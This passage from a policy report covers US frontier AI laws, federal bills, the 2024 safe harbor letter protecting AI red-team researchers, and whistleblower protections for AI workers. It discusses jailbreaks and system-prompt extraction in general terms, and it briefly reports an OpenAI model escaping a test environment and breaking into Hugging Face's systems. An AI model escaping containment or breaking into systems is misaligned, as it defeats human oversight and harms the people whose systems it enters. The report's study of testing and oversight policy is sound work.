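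All three states define catastrophic risk in the same words. Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty estimated that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that they had set a national standard in practice. That standard helps both camps where it creates a duty to disclose or report. It also spreads California's definition of harm, which becomes a little harder to replace each time another state copies it.

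### Proposals in Congress

The federal bills are still proposals. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. It also would have required disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

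On July 23 the two representatives introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a LessWrong post, welcomed the move from draft to bill in seven weeks. Here too, the frontier rules went ahead while the provision that mattered most to workers stayed in the draft. As introduced, the bill called for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills passed committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

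By December, the FRONTIER Act had been revised and had two rival bills, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, whereas SB 1047 would have left the developer to judge first whether a model was safe to release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

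The table compares these proposals with the three state laws. The FRONTIER column describes the bill as introduced in July. The federal columns are based on published summaries, so a bill's text may include a measure even where its column shows a dash.

| Measure | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher safe harbor | No | No | No | — | — | — |
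| Whistleblower protection | Safety employees | No | Safety employees | — | — | — |
| Transparency | Frameworks, model reports | Frameworks, model reports | Model reports; frameworks from 2028 | Frameworks, model cards | — | — |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Yes | — | — |
| Third-party audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Yes | Government approval instead | Government evaluators instead |
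| Developer liability | State fines only | State fines only | State fines only | — | — | Yes, for harm to third parties |

The empty first row is surprising because a safe harbor for researchers would cost developers little compared with audits or lawsuits. The last row is easier to explain because liability could cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine, which gives companies the strongest reason to resist it.

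### What ethics advocates got

The committee wrote that bias, deepfakes, privacy violations and job losses were already having real-world effects, while experts still disagreed about how likely humans were to lose control of AI. SB 53 regulates the risk of losing control but not the harms already occurring. The marginal-risk test helps explain that choice, but people who have already lost a job or an apartment because of a faulty algorithm are unlikely to be satisfied by it.

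Ethics advocates did gain a few things from SB 53. Frontier developers must publish their models' intended uses and any general restrictions on them, which could help a campaigner show that an employer used a model for something its maker had ruled out. The law also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI. Of the group's 14 seats, three are for labor representatives and three for public-interest groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. But this provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the group dissolves once it delivers its report.

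They gave up little in return, at least on paper. SB 53 leaves other legal rights intact, and the only new city and county rules it blocks are those on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city can still act against algorithmic discrimination. Illinois went further and reserved all regulation of frontier models to the state, which could stop Chicago from passing its own rules on other harms from those models.

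The ethics camp's demands mostly went into other bills. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). One of them, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Unlike any of the frontier laws, it also lets people injured by a violation sue.

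Bills on automated decisions did worse. AB 1018 would have given people rights when software helps decide matters such as jobs and housing, but it stalled in the Senate in 2025. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced it, chairs the committee that analyzed SB 53. SB 7 would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7 and also supported SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 7 two weeks after signing SB 53.

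## What did the 2024 safe harbor letter ask for, and what has come of it?

In March 2024, AI researchers published an open letter asking AI companies not to sue people or close their accounts for testing the companies' products in good faith. More than 350 people had signed it by June (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, 2024). The idea has since become a voluntary industry standard, but none of the three state frontier laws includes it.

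### Why testers were afraid

To test whether a chatbot will help build a weapon, a person has to ask it to. AI companies' usage policies forbid such requests, as well as generating hate speech, misinformation or abusive images. A user who breaks the policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company may close the account or sue.

The letter's organizers set out the problem in a 23-author paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024). They found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited common tests such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers can run Meta's Llama models on their own computers, but they can reach most leading models only through an account, and losing it also cuts off their other projects that use it.

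Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They do describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned Southen twice and changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who try to violate intellectual property rights. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

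The fear of lawsuits rests on less direct evidence. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization, and security researchers have faced claims under it. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in court that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking.

Some companies run access programs for outside researchers but choose who gets in. Longpre and colleagues report that some applicants never hear back, and that researchers widely believe it helps to know someone at OpenAI. Researchers who are admitted may still lack protection. OpenAI's program offered up to $1,000 in credits in 2025 but applied its standard usage policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

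It is hard to say how much research this prevents. Longpre et al. based their account of researchers' fears on informal conversations with colleagues, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who gave up or never started. They also write that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Some of the damage would be hard to see because a nervous researcher may choose a milder test, such as one that produces offensive text instead of offensive images.

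### Seven companies compared

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven developers as of early 2024. "Partly" means that a company met a criterion with significant limits.

| Company | Pays for reports of security flaws | Promises not to sue good-faith testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons when it blocks a user | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
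| Google | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | Partly |

No company earned a full "yes" for its promise not to sue. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, and reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported the results immediately, but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI came closest. In January 2024, before the letter came out, it responded to a draft of the paper by extending its promise to "academic model safety research", though it left unclear what that phrase covered.

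### The two requests

DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reproduced the letter's two requests.

The first is a **legal safe harbor** for "good faith independent AI safety, security, and trustworthiness research". To qualify, researchers must follow established vulnerability disclosure rules, which cover what testing is allowed, how to report a flaw and how long to wait before publishing. The letter asks companies to "indemnify" this research, which usually means covering someone's losses, but the paper describes only an assurance that the company will not sue. The assurance would not protect researchers from criminal charges, and generating certain images is a crime in some places whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues look to governments to address that problem.

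They consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. In a dispute, the researcher would have to justify the work afterward, in court if necessary.

Second, the letter asks companies to make access fairer by letting independent reviewers assess researchers' applications. This is meant to stop companies from selecting their own evaluators and to keep researchers who follow the rules from losing their accounts. The paper calls this a **technical safe harbor** and describes two ways to provide it. A company could let universities and nonprofits approve researchers and hold those institutions responsible for any misuse. Meta has done something similar for its social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Or the company could keep control of access but publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals, ideally to an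 outside reviewer.

Both protections would cover research into any flaw, including every kind of output that a usage policy forbids. Both would also be voluntary.

### One test, with and without protection

Suppose a university linguist wants to know whether a chatbot that refuses to give self-harm instructions in English also refuses in Zulu. She applies to the company's access program and hears nothing, so she uses her own account. After a few hundred prompts, an automated filter flags her and the company suspends the account without explanation. She could open another with a different credit card, but that might break the terms again. If she has already found that the chatbot gives the instructions in Zulu, she doesn't know whether publishing will bring a letter from the company's lawyers. She may tell a few friends and drop the project.

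Longpre and colleagues sketch a procedure that would change this at each step.

1. The linguist registers her project in advance. She gives her name, her university, the code that identifies her account, the forbidden content she plans to request and her dates.
2. The filter flags her account as before, but the company now looks for a registration before it acts. If it finds none, it can suspend the account.
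3. The company checks that she belongs to a recognized research institution, that her violations match the registered topic and dates, and that she hasn't broken the disclosure rules. If all three hold, she would normally keep her account.
4. She reports the flaw through the same system, waits for the required period and publishes.
5. If the company still has concerns and suspends her, it explains why to her supervisor or university. She can appeal, and she should have an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

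The legal safe harbor would protect her from a lawsuit throughout, as long as she had followed the rules.

Under the third step, Southen, the artist whose suspension is the paper's main example, might have failed the check on institutions. This version of the technical safe harbor depends partly on where a person works, whereas the legal one depends on how the person behaves. Longpre and colleagues would count nonprofits such as EleutherAI and Masakhane as recognized institutions, so an artist or journalist might find one to vouch for the project. They concede that companies could approve only a few partners and leave out the more critical ones.

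### Who backed the letter

The first 300 or so signers included researchers, academics, creative workers, journalists and lawyers, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. These professions don't show whether the signers were AI ethics or catastrophic-risk advocates, and many may be neither.

The letter's links to the ethics camp are easier to trace. Its proposals are modeled on practices in the computer security industry, where many companies publish disclosure rules and pay "bug bounties" to people who find flaws. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers. That year the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, published a report on extending bug bounties to algorithmic harms. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues note in their launch post, *A safe harbor for AI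 evaluation and red teaming*, that the league has also proposed legal protection for outside auditors of proprietary systems.

ARVA, a group that works on AI flaws and includes one of the paper's authors, connected the letter to the league's report. ARVA's *Safe Harbor Letter* argued that even voluntary policies could bring deeper change, because companies that receive reports of harm would have to learn how to act on them.

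On the catastrophic-risk side, Longpre presented the proposal at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. In that talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that some researchers fear losing the chance of a job at the companies they test. Stronger evidence of support from that side came in November 2025, when the *AI 2027* team endorsed safe harbors for independent researchers in a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor. Both had helped write the safe harbor paper, so their opponents were accepting a measure the two had already proposed.

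### The attempt to change copyright law

Some of the letter's organizers also asked the government for protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions, and security researchers already have one. In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI.

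The Hacking Policy Council, which advocates legal protection for security testers, asked for a broader version, as did a group of academics, several of whom had co-written the paper. The council first proposed to protect research on AI "alignment", a word that catastrophic-risk advocates often use. The academics preferred "trustworthiness" because it was more common and had a broader definition, and the council agreed. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in support of such research. Representatives of app makers, copyright owners, and the organizations that manage copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the request.

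In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights recommended against the exemption. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she concluded that Section 1201 wasn't what stood in its way. She considered three barriers that the researchers had described:

- **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account still logs in with a valid password. Most district courts that have considered the matter do not count that as breaking a lock, even if it violates the terms of service.
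- **Rate limits.** These restrict how often a user can send prompts. A researcher who waits before sending the next prompt is obeying the limit.
- **Safeguards.** A jailbreak is a cleverly worded prompt, and the system processes it like any other. It doesn't disable anything.

She thought the real obstacle was the companies' control over their own closed systems. She cited the safe harbor paper, in which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. She added that an exemption might even do harm by implying that other researchers were breaking the law when they probably weren't.

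She also found the evidence of fear too vague. *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024), from the Hacking Policy Council and the academics, had cited the open letter's many signatures as a sign that researchers were holding back. The Register wanted examples of projects dropped because of Section 1201, and nobody supplied one. The record did show that account bans could limit research. One team had cut short its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, after repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. But the same team had tested OpenAI, Microsoft and Google systems without reporting any trouble. Klyman and colleagues responded to examples like these by arguing that much of the published research comes from labs with direct connections to the companies, while thousands of less connected researchers may not take the risk.

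The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which supported the exemption, still called the reasoning "good news" in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* because it implied that common testing techniques do not violate Section 1201 on their own.

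That is reassuring, but it is not a guarantee. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought a jailbreak designed to extract a model's hidden instructions would break a digital lock, and it supported the exemption. The ruling also does not affect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Register suggested that Congress might want to act.

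### What companies have promised since

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which shares six authors with the earlier paper, reported in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. The safe harbor that IBM (2025) published that month is narrow. It protects good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not cover someone who finds that a model favors one race over another. A company can evidently be open about its own work and still give outsiders little protection. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 developers on what they disclose, and IBM scored 95 out of 100, far above the average of 40.

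The closest thing to what the letter asked for came from HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies. In January 2026 it introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that does so agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. The last promise goes further than the paper did.

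The terms in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* cover attempts to bypass safeguards and tests for unintended outputs. Traditional security research falls under HackerOne's older safe harbor, which a company can adopt separately. A company may neither decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith nor withdraw protection retroactively. These terms deal with the main defect that Longpre and colleagues found in Anthropic's and Meta's policies.

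HackerOne's terms meet less of the second request. The exemptions from terms of service might protect some accounts, but no independent reviewer hears appeals or approves applicants. If a company and a researcher disagree about good faith, they are supposed to consult best practices and standards. Each company also decides which of its products the program covers. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version.

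HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but doesn't name any company that has adopted the AI terms. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI chose members of its testing network from applicants and decided which of them to use, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but told them not to reveal one without "notice" from the company, because it wanted to coordinate the timing. Disclosure rules in security research usually govern timing, and the letter accepts them.

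HackerOne also lists the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* as an influence. It covers how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. Reporting matters to a safe harbor because a tester can't follow a company's disclosure rules if the company has none for biased or dangerous outputs.

Voluntary promises may not achieve much more. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. A year later, Klyman and colleagues wrote that few had kept the pledge and that several had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them.

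They offered Congress two ways to do that. One was to add AI to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, whose Section 9 contains a safe harbor for research on social media but probably excludes generative AI. The other was to expand a Defense Department bug bounty program, which Congress had created for security flaws in AI models, to also cover "unsafe model behaviors". The bounty would have rewarded testers but not protected their accounts at other companies.

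### Could a safe harbor protect the wrong people?

Longpre and colleagues have a fairly good answer to the objection that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Their safe harbor would not cover anything already illegal, and it would protect only people who follow the disclosure rules. Under the registration procedure, a company could still suspend anyone who had not registered or who strayed from the stated topic. A criminal could lie on the form but would also need a university or nonprofit to back the project.

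Dangerous findings from honest researchers are harder to deal with. Klyman and colleagues say that safety testing creates no additional risk, because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway and secrecy is a poor defense. This argument works best for ordinary software, where the details of a flaw become harmless once the company fixes it. An AI company may not be able to fix a jailbreak before the waiting period ends. And if a test produces working instructions for a weapon, those instructions remain dangerous even after the company fixes the model. A court can later decide that the researcher shouldn't have published them, but it can't undo the disclosure.

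The paper leaves room for stricter treatment of the most dangerous exploits. Longpre and colleagues note that disclosure policies typically include special criteria for them, but they don't propose any for AI. They also admit that wider access could make it harder to ensure that everyone follows the rules, and that the risk of misuse needs more empirical study. So the objection is a good reason to restrict what testers may publish about weapons, but a much weaker reason to deny protection to people who test for bias or plagiarism, since their findings would be of little use to an attacker.

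### Where the camps part

The letter covers tests that matter to both camps, and its supporters have emphasized different ones for different audiences. The copyright petition began with bias. Klyman and colleagues' memo to Congress focused mostly on national security, including whether someone could jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to threaten the United States.

The camps are likely to disagree over who qualifies and what they may publish. Catastrophic-risk advocates could reasonably want tests of weapons-related abilities limited to a short list of approved testers who report in private. Those conditions would ruin much of the work that ethics advocates care about. The people best placed to notice that a system treats them unfairly often lack the backing of a research institution, and publicity may be their only way to get a company to respond.

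Researchers who test for copyright infringement are especially exposed to legal threats and loss of access. Midjourney threatened legal action over such testing, and Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit. Companies have a financial reason to discourage research that could help people sue them, and catastrophic-risk advocates have no particular reason to defend it. OpenAI's 2024 promise to protect "academic model safety research" would probably cover a university team that tests for help with weapons, but it's much less clear that it would cover an artist looking for copied pictures.

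## Which warnings by AI company employees should the law protect?

Employees may know what outside testers of a product do not, such as which tests managers skipped and which warnings they ignored. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates is legal. Since January 2026, California has protected some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only from a limited group of workers. A broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has supporters in both camps but has not moved out of committee.

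### Dangers that break no law

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them.

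The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only by government employees. Federal laws for private companies usually deal with one industry or one kind of wrongdoing. Railroad workers, for example, are protected when they report a hazardous condition even if it breaks no rule, as Bullock and Arnold noted in their comments to the state, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). No federal law gives AI workers equivalent protection.

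California's general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report a violation of any law to a government agency or a superior. It doesn't cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law. New York and Illinois protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, and New York's law also covers contractors. So although New York dropped the whistleblower section from its RAISE Act, AI workers there have broader protection in some respects than California's AI law provides. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

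### The price of speaking

Many AI employees receive much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or similar rights that they earn over several years and can sell only at certain times. Median self-reported pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). An employee can easily have several years' salary tied up in the company.

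A company can use departing workers' equity to buy their silence. It can let them keep the equity only if they sign a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticize the company. Anyone who wants to stay free to give warnings later must then give up the equity. Immigrants face a further risk because many of their visas depend on the employer's sponsorship, so they may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

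### From Google to OpenAI

AI ethics researchers faced this problem first. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and in 2020 co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru objected and left that December. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. San Francisco Public Press reported that Google then fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, after she protested Gebru's dismissal.

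The paper did not accuse Google of breaking the law, so a law protecting employees who report violations would have been of little use to Gebru. In 2021 Google employees called for stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, three years before OpenAI's staff did, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

That October, California passed the Silenced No More Act after a campaign by Ifeoma Ozoma, who had accused Pinterest of racial discrimination. The act restricts agreements that stop workers from talking about harassment, discrimination and other unlawful acts in the workplace. Workers can tell reporters as well as officials about such acts, which is more than the newer AI laws allow. But the act would not cover a warning about a dangerous but legal product.

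OpenAI's exit agreements led catastrophic-risk advocates to the same demand. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, quit the company in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. William Saunders, another former employee, told the Senate that departing staff also had to promise not to reveal that they had signed.

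In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies, rather than lawmakers, to do the following:

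- stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization
- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not punish people who go public after other channels have failed

The letter's list of risks ranged from deeper inequality to human extinction, so ethics advocates could have endorsed much of it. At a Senate hearing that September, Mitchell and Saunders both testified about the threats that whistleblowers face. Mitchell described the whistleblower as a person alone against a rich company whose lawyers are waiting for the smallest mistake.

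### What the federal bill would do

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. Grassley had earlier challenged OpenAI over its contracts. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the contracts required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI said it had since fixed the contracts.

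The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It isn't limited to frontier developers, since an "employer" is anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work. Workers could report three things, as long as they reasonably believed what they reported, according to the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI
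- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

They could take the report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. The list doesn't include reporters, academics or outside safety groups.

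Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades and do not require a catastrophe. But the words "failure to appropriately respond" are new to federal whistleblower law, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete them. A worker might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A company that had added a warning label to a dangerous model could argue that it had responded and that the worker was not protected. The phrase is the bill's worst drafting problem and would affect reports of present dangers as much as catastrophic ones.

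A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a federal jury if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. The worker would need to show only that the warning contributed to the punishment. Successful workers would get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and damages, including legal costs. An employer could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. Arbitration is private and can keep a dispute out of public view.

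The bill provides for double back pay but doesn't specify whether that includes equity. If it doesn't, the median Anthropic engineer who lost a year's work would receive roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about what they would have earned that year with equity, and nothing for shares due in later years. Gitau and colleagues propose explicitly including equity and letting regulators fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for retaliation.

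They also argue that canceling a confidentiality agreement after someone has spoken doesn't help a worker who stays quiet because they believe the agreement is binding. The SEC already bars companies from impeding reports to it, including through contracts, and the bill could copy that rule.

Luskin proposes a different addition: protecting reports that a company broke its own safety protocols. OpenAI's staff alleged that the company did this when it rushed the testing of GPT-4 Omni. Bullock and Arnold warn against protecting only these reports, because companies would then have a reason to adopt weak protocols. Luskin's addition would carry less of that risk because the law would protect other kinds of reports too.

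### Who signed the coalition letter

In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in support of the bill, which is before his committee. Senator Chuck Grassley's office published their names. The grouping below is approximate.

| Main concern | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, at least in part | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Secure AI Project |
| Present harms to consumers, workers, children or civil liberties | Center for Democracy & Technology, Center for Humane Technology, Demand Progress, Design It For Us Coalition, National Consumers League, National Employment Law Project, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project, Working Partnerships USA, Young People's Alliance |
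| Whistleblowers and fraud | Government Accountability Project, National Whistleblower Center, Psst.org, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, The Signals Network |
| Hard to place | Center for Youth and AI, CoFund, National Decency Coalition, NoSo November |

The letter is good evidence that groups from both sides accept the same legal text. As with SB 53, though, campaigners represent the present-harms side, and neither DAIR nor Data & Society signed. Few catastrophic-risk groups appear to have signed, but the Center for AI Policy, which worked on catastrophic risk, had already backed the bill. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025) lists it among six endorsers. The letter addressed both sides' concerns, citing powerful models released without safeguards and former staff who had revealed harms to young people.

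### Where the bill stands

According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the Senate referred the bill to committee the day Grassley introduced it and had taken no further action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. In October, the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original bill.

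*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the discussion draft from June 2026, has its own whistleblower section, and its opening lines closely follow Grassley's bill. Obernolte also introduced the House version of that bill with Ted Lieu, a Democrat. But the draft included a three-year bar on state regulation. Whistleblower groups were unlikely to welcome that combination, because they had written to Congress in December 2025 to support Grassley's bill and oppose federal preemption.

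### What SB 53 protects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers in two tiers. Any employee of a frontier developer can report a violation of SB 53, because Labor Code section 1102.5 already protects reports of lawbreaking. A large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its published safety framework or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so its staff are protected if they report either to the state.

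A smaller group, called "covered employees", may also report dangers even when the company has broken no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, so the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies too. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee with authority to act.

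Some of the law's provisions are stronger than the federal bill's. According to FindLaw, a frontier developer may not make a contract that prevents a covered employee from giving a protected warning. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share reports with directors every quarter. A judge can halt retaliation while a case continues, and must consider how the retaliation might frighten other staff.

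California can fine a company $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The institute also found that workers may use the internal reporting channel in good faith but are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, so someone who is sincere but mistaken could lose both anonymity and the job.

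Most criticism concerns the people whom the September 2025 amendments left out, including board members and contractors, who often outnumber employees at AI companies. It is not yet clear which employees the law still covers. The institute thinks "covered employee" could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. The law also applies to few companies. In January 2026 the institute could identify only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI.

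The law's list of past harms helps define which employees qualify for protection, but it doesn't limit what they may report. Any employee can report a violation before anyone gets hurt, so San Francisco Public Press overstates the problem when it reports that workers have protection only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but few engineers could say with confidence whether a new danger threatens 49 people or 51, and that doubt may keep them quiet.

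### Three warnings under three laws

Suppose three employees work in California for a large frontier developer, and each reports a different problem to a government agency. The first learns that the company released a model without running a test it had promised in its published safety framework. The second finds that the company's recruiting software illegally screens out women. The third discovers that a new model gives expert help with making a pathogen and that managers plan to release it anyway.

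| Disclosure | SB 53's own protection | Ordinary California labor law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped safety test | Yes, for covered employees | Yes, because SB 53 makes breaking the framework illegal | Only if the company mishandled a substantial and specific danger |
| Discriminatory hiring tool | No | Yes, as a report of illegal discrimination | Yes, as a violation of federal law involving AI |
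| Model that could aid a biological attack | Yes, for covered employees | No, unless the company also broke a law | Probably, if the company's response was inadequate |

Small changes to the facts would change these employees' protection. If the skipped test appeared only in an internal manual, the first employee would lose the protection of ordinary labor law and would have to show a catastrophic danger under SB 53. The federal bill might not help either, since it covers violations of federal law but not state AI laws. If the third employee were a contractor, only the federal bill would apply.

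The hiring case is the easiest because discrimination in hiring is already illegal. But many harms that ethics researchers study are legal. If the second employee had instead found that a chatbot gave worse answers to people who write in a regional dialect, none of the three laws would clearly protect her.

### The departures of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In June a former xAI engineer sued the company, saying it fired him for repeatedly warning about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. If an engineer raises both camps' concerns, California's AI law might cover only some of them.

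Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had the clearest political effect. It was a major reason three senators began work on a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But Coxon warned the public, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects public warnings.

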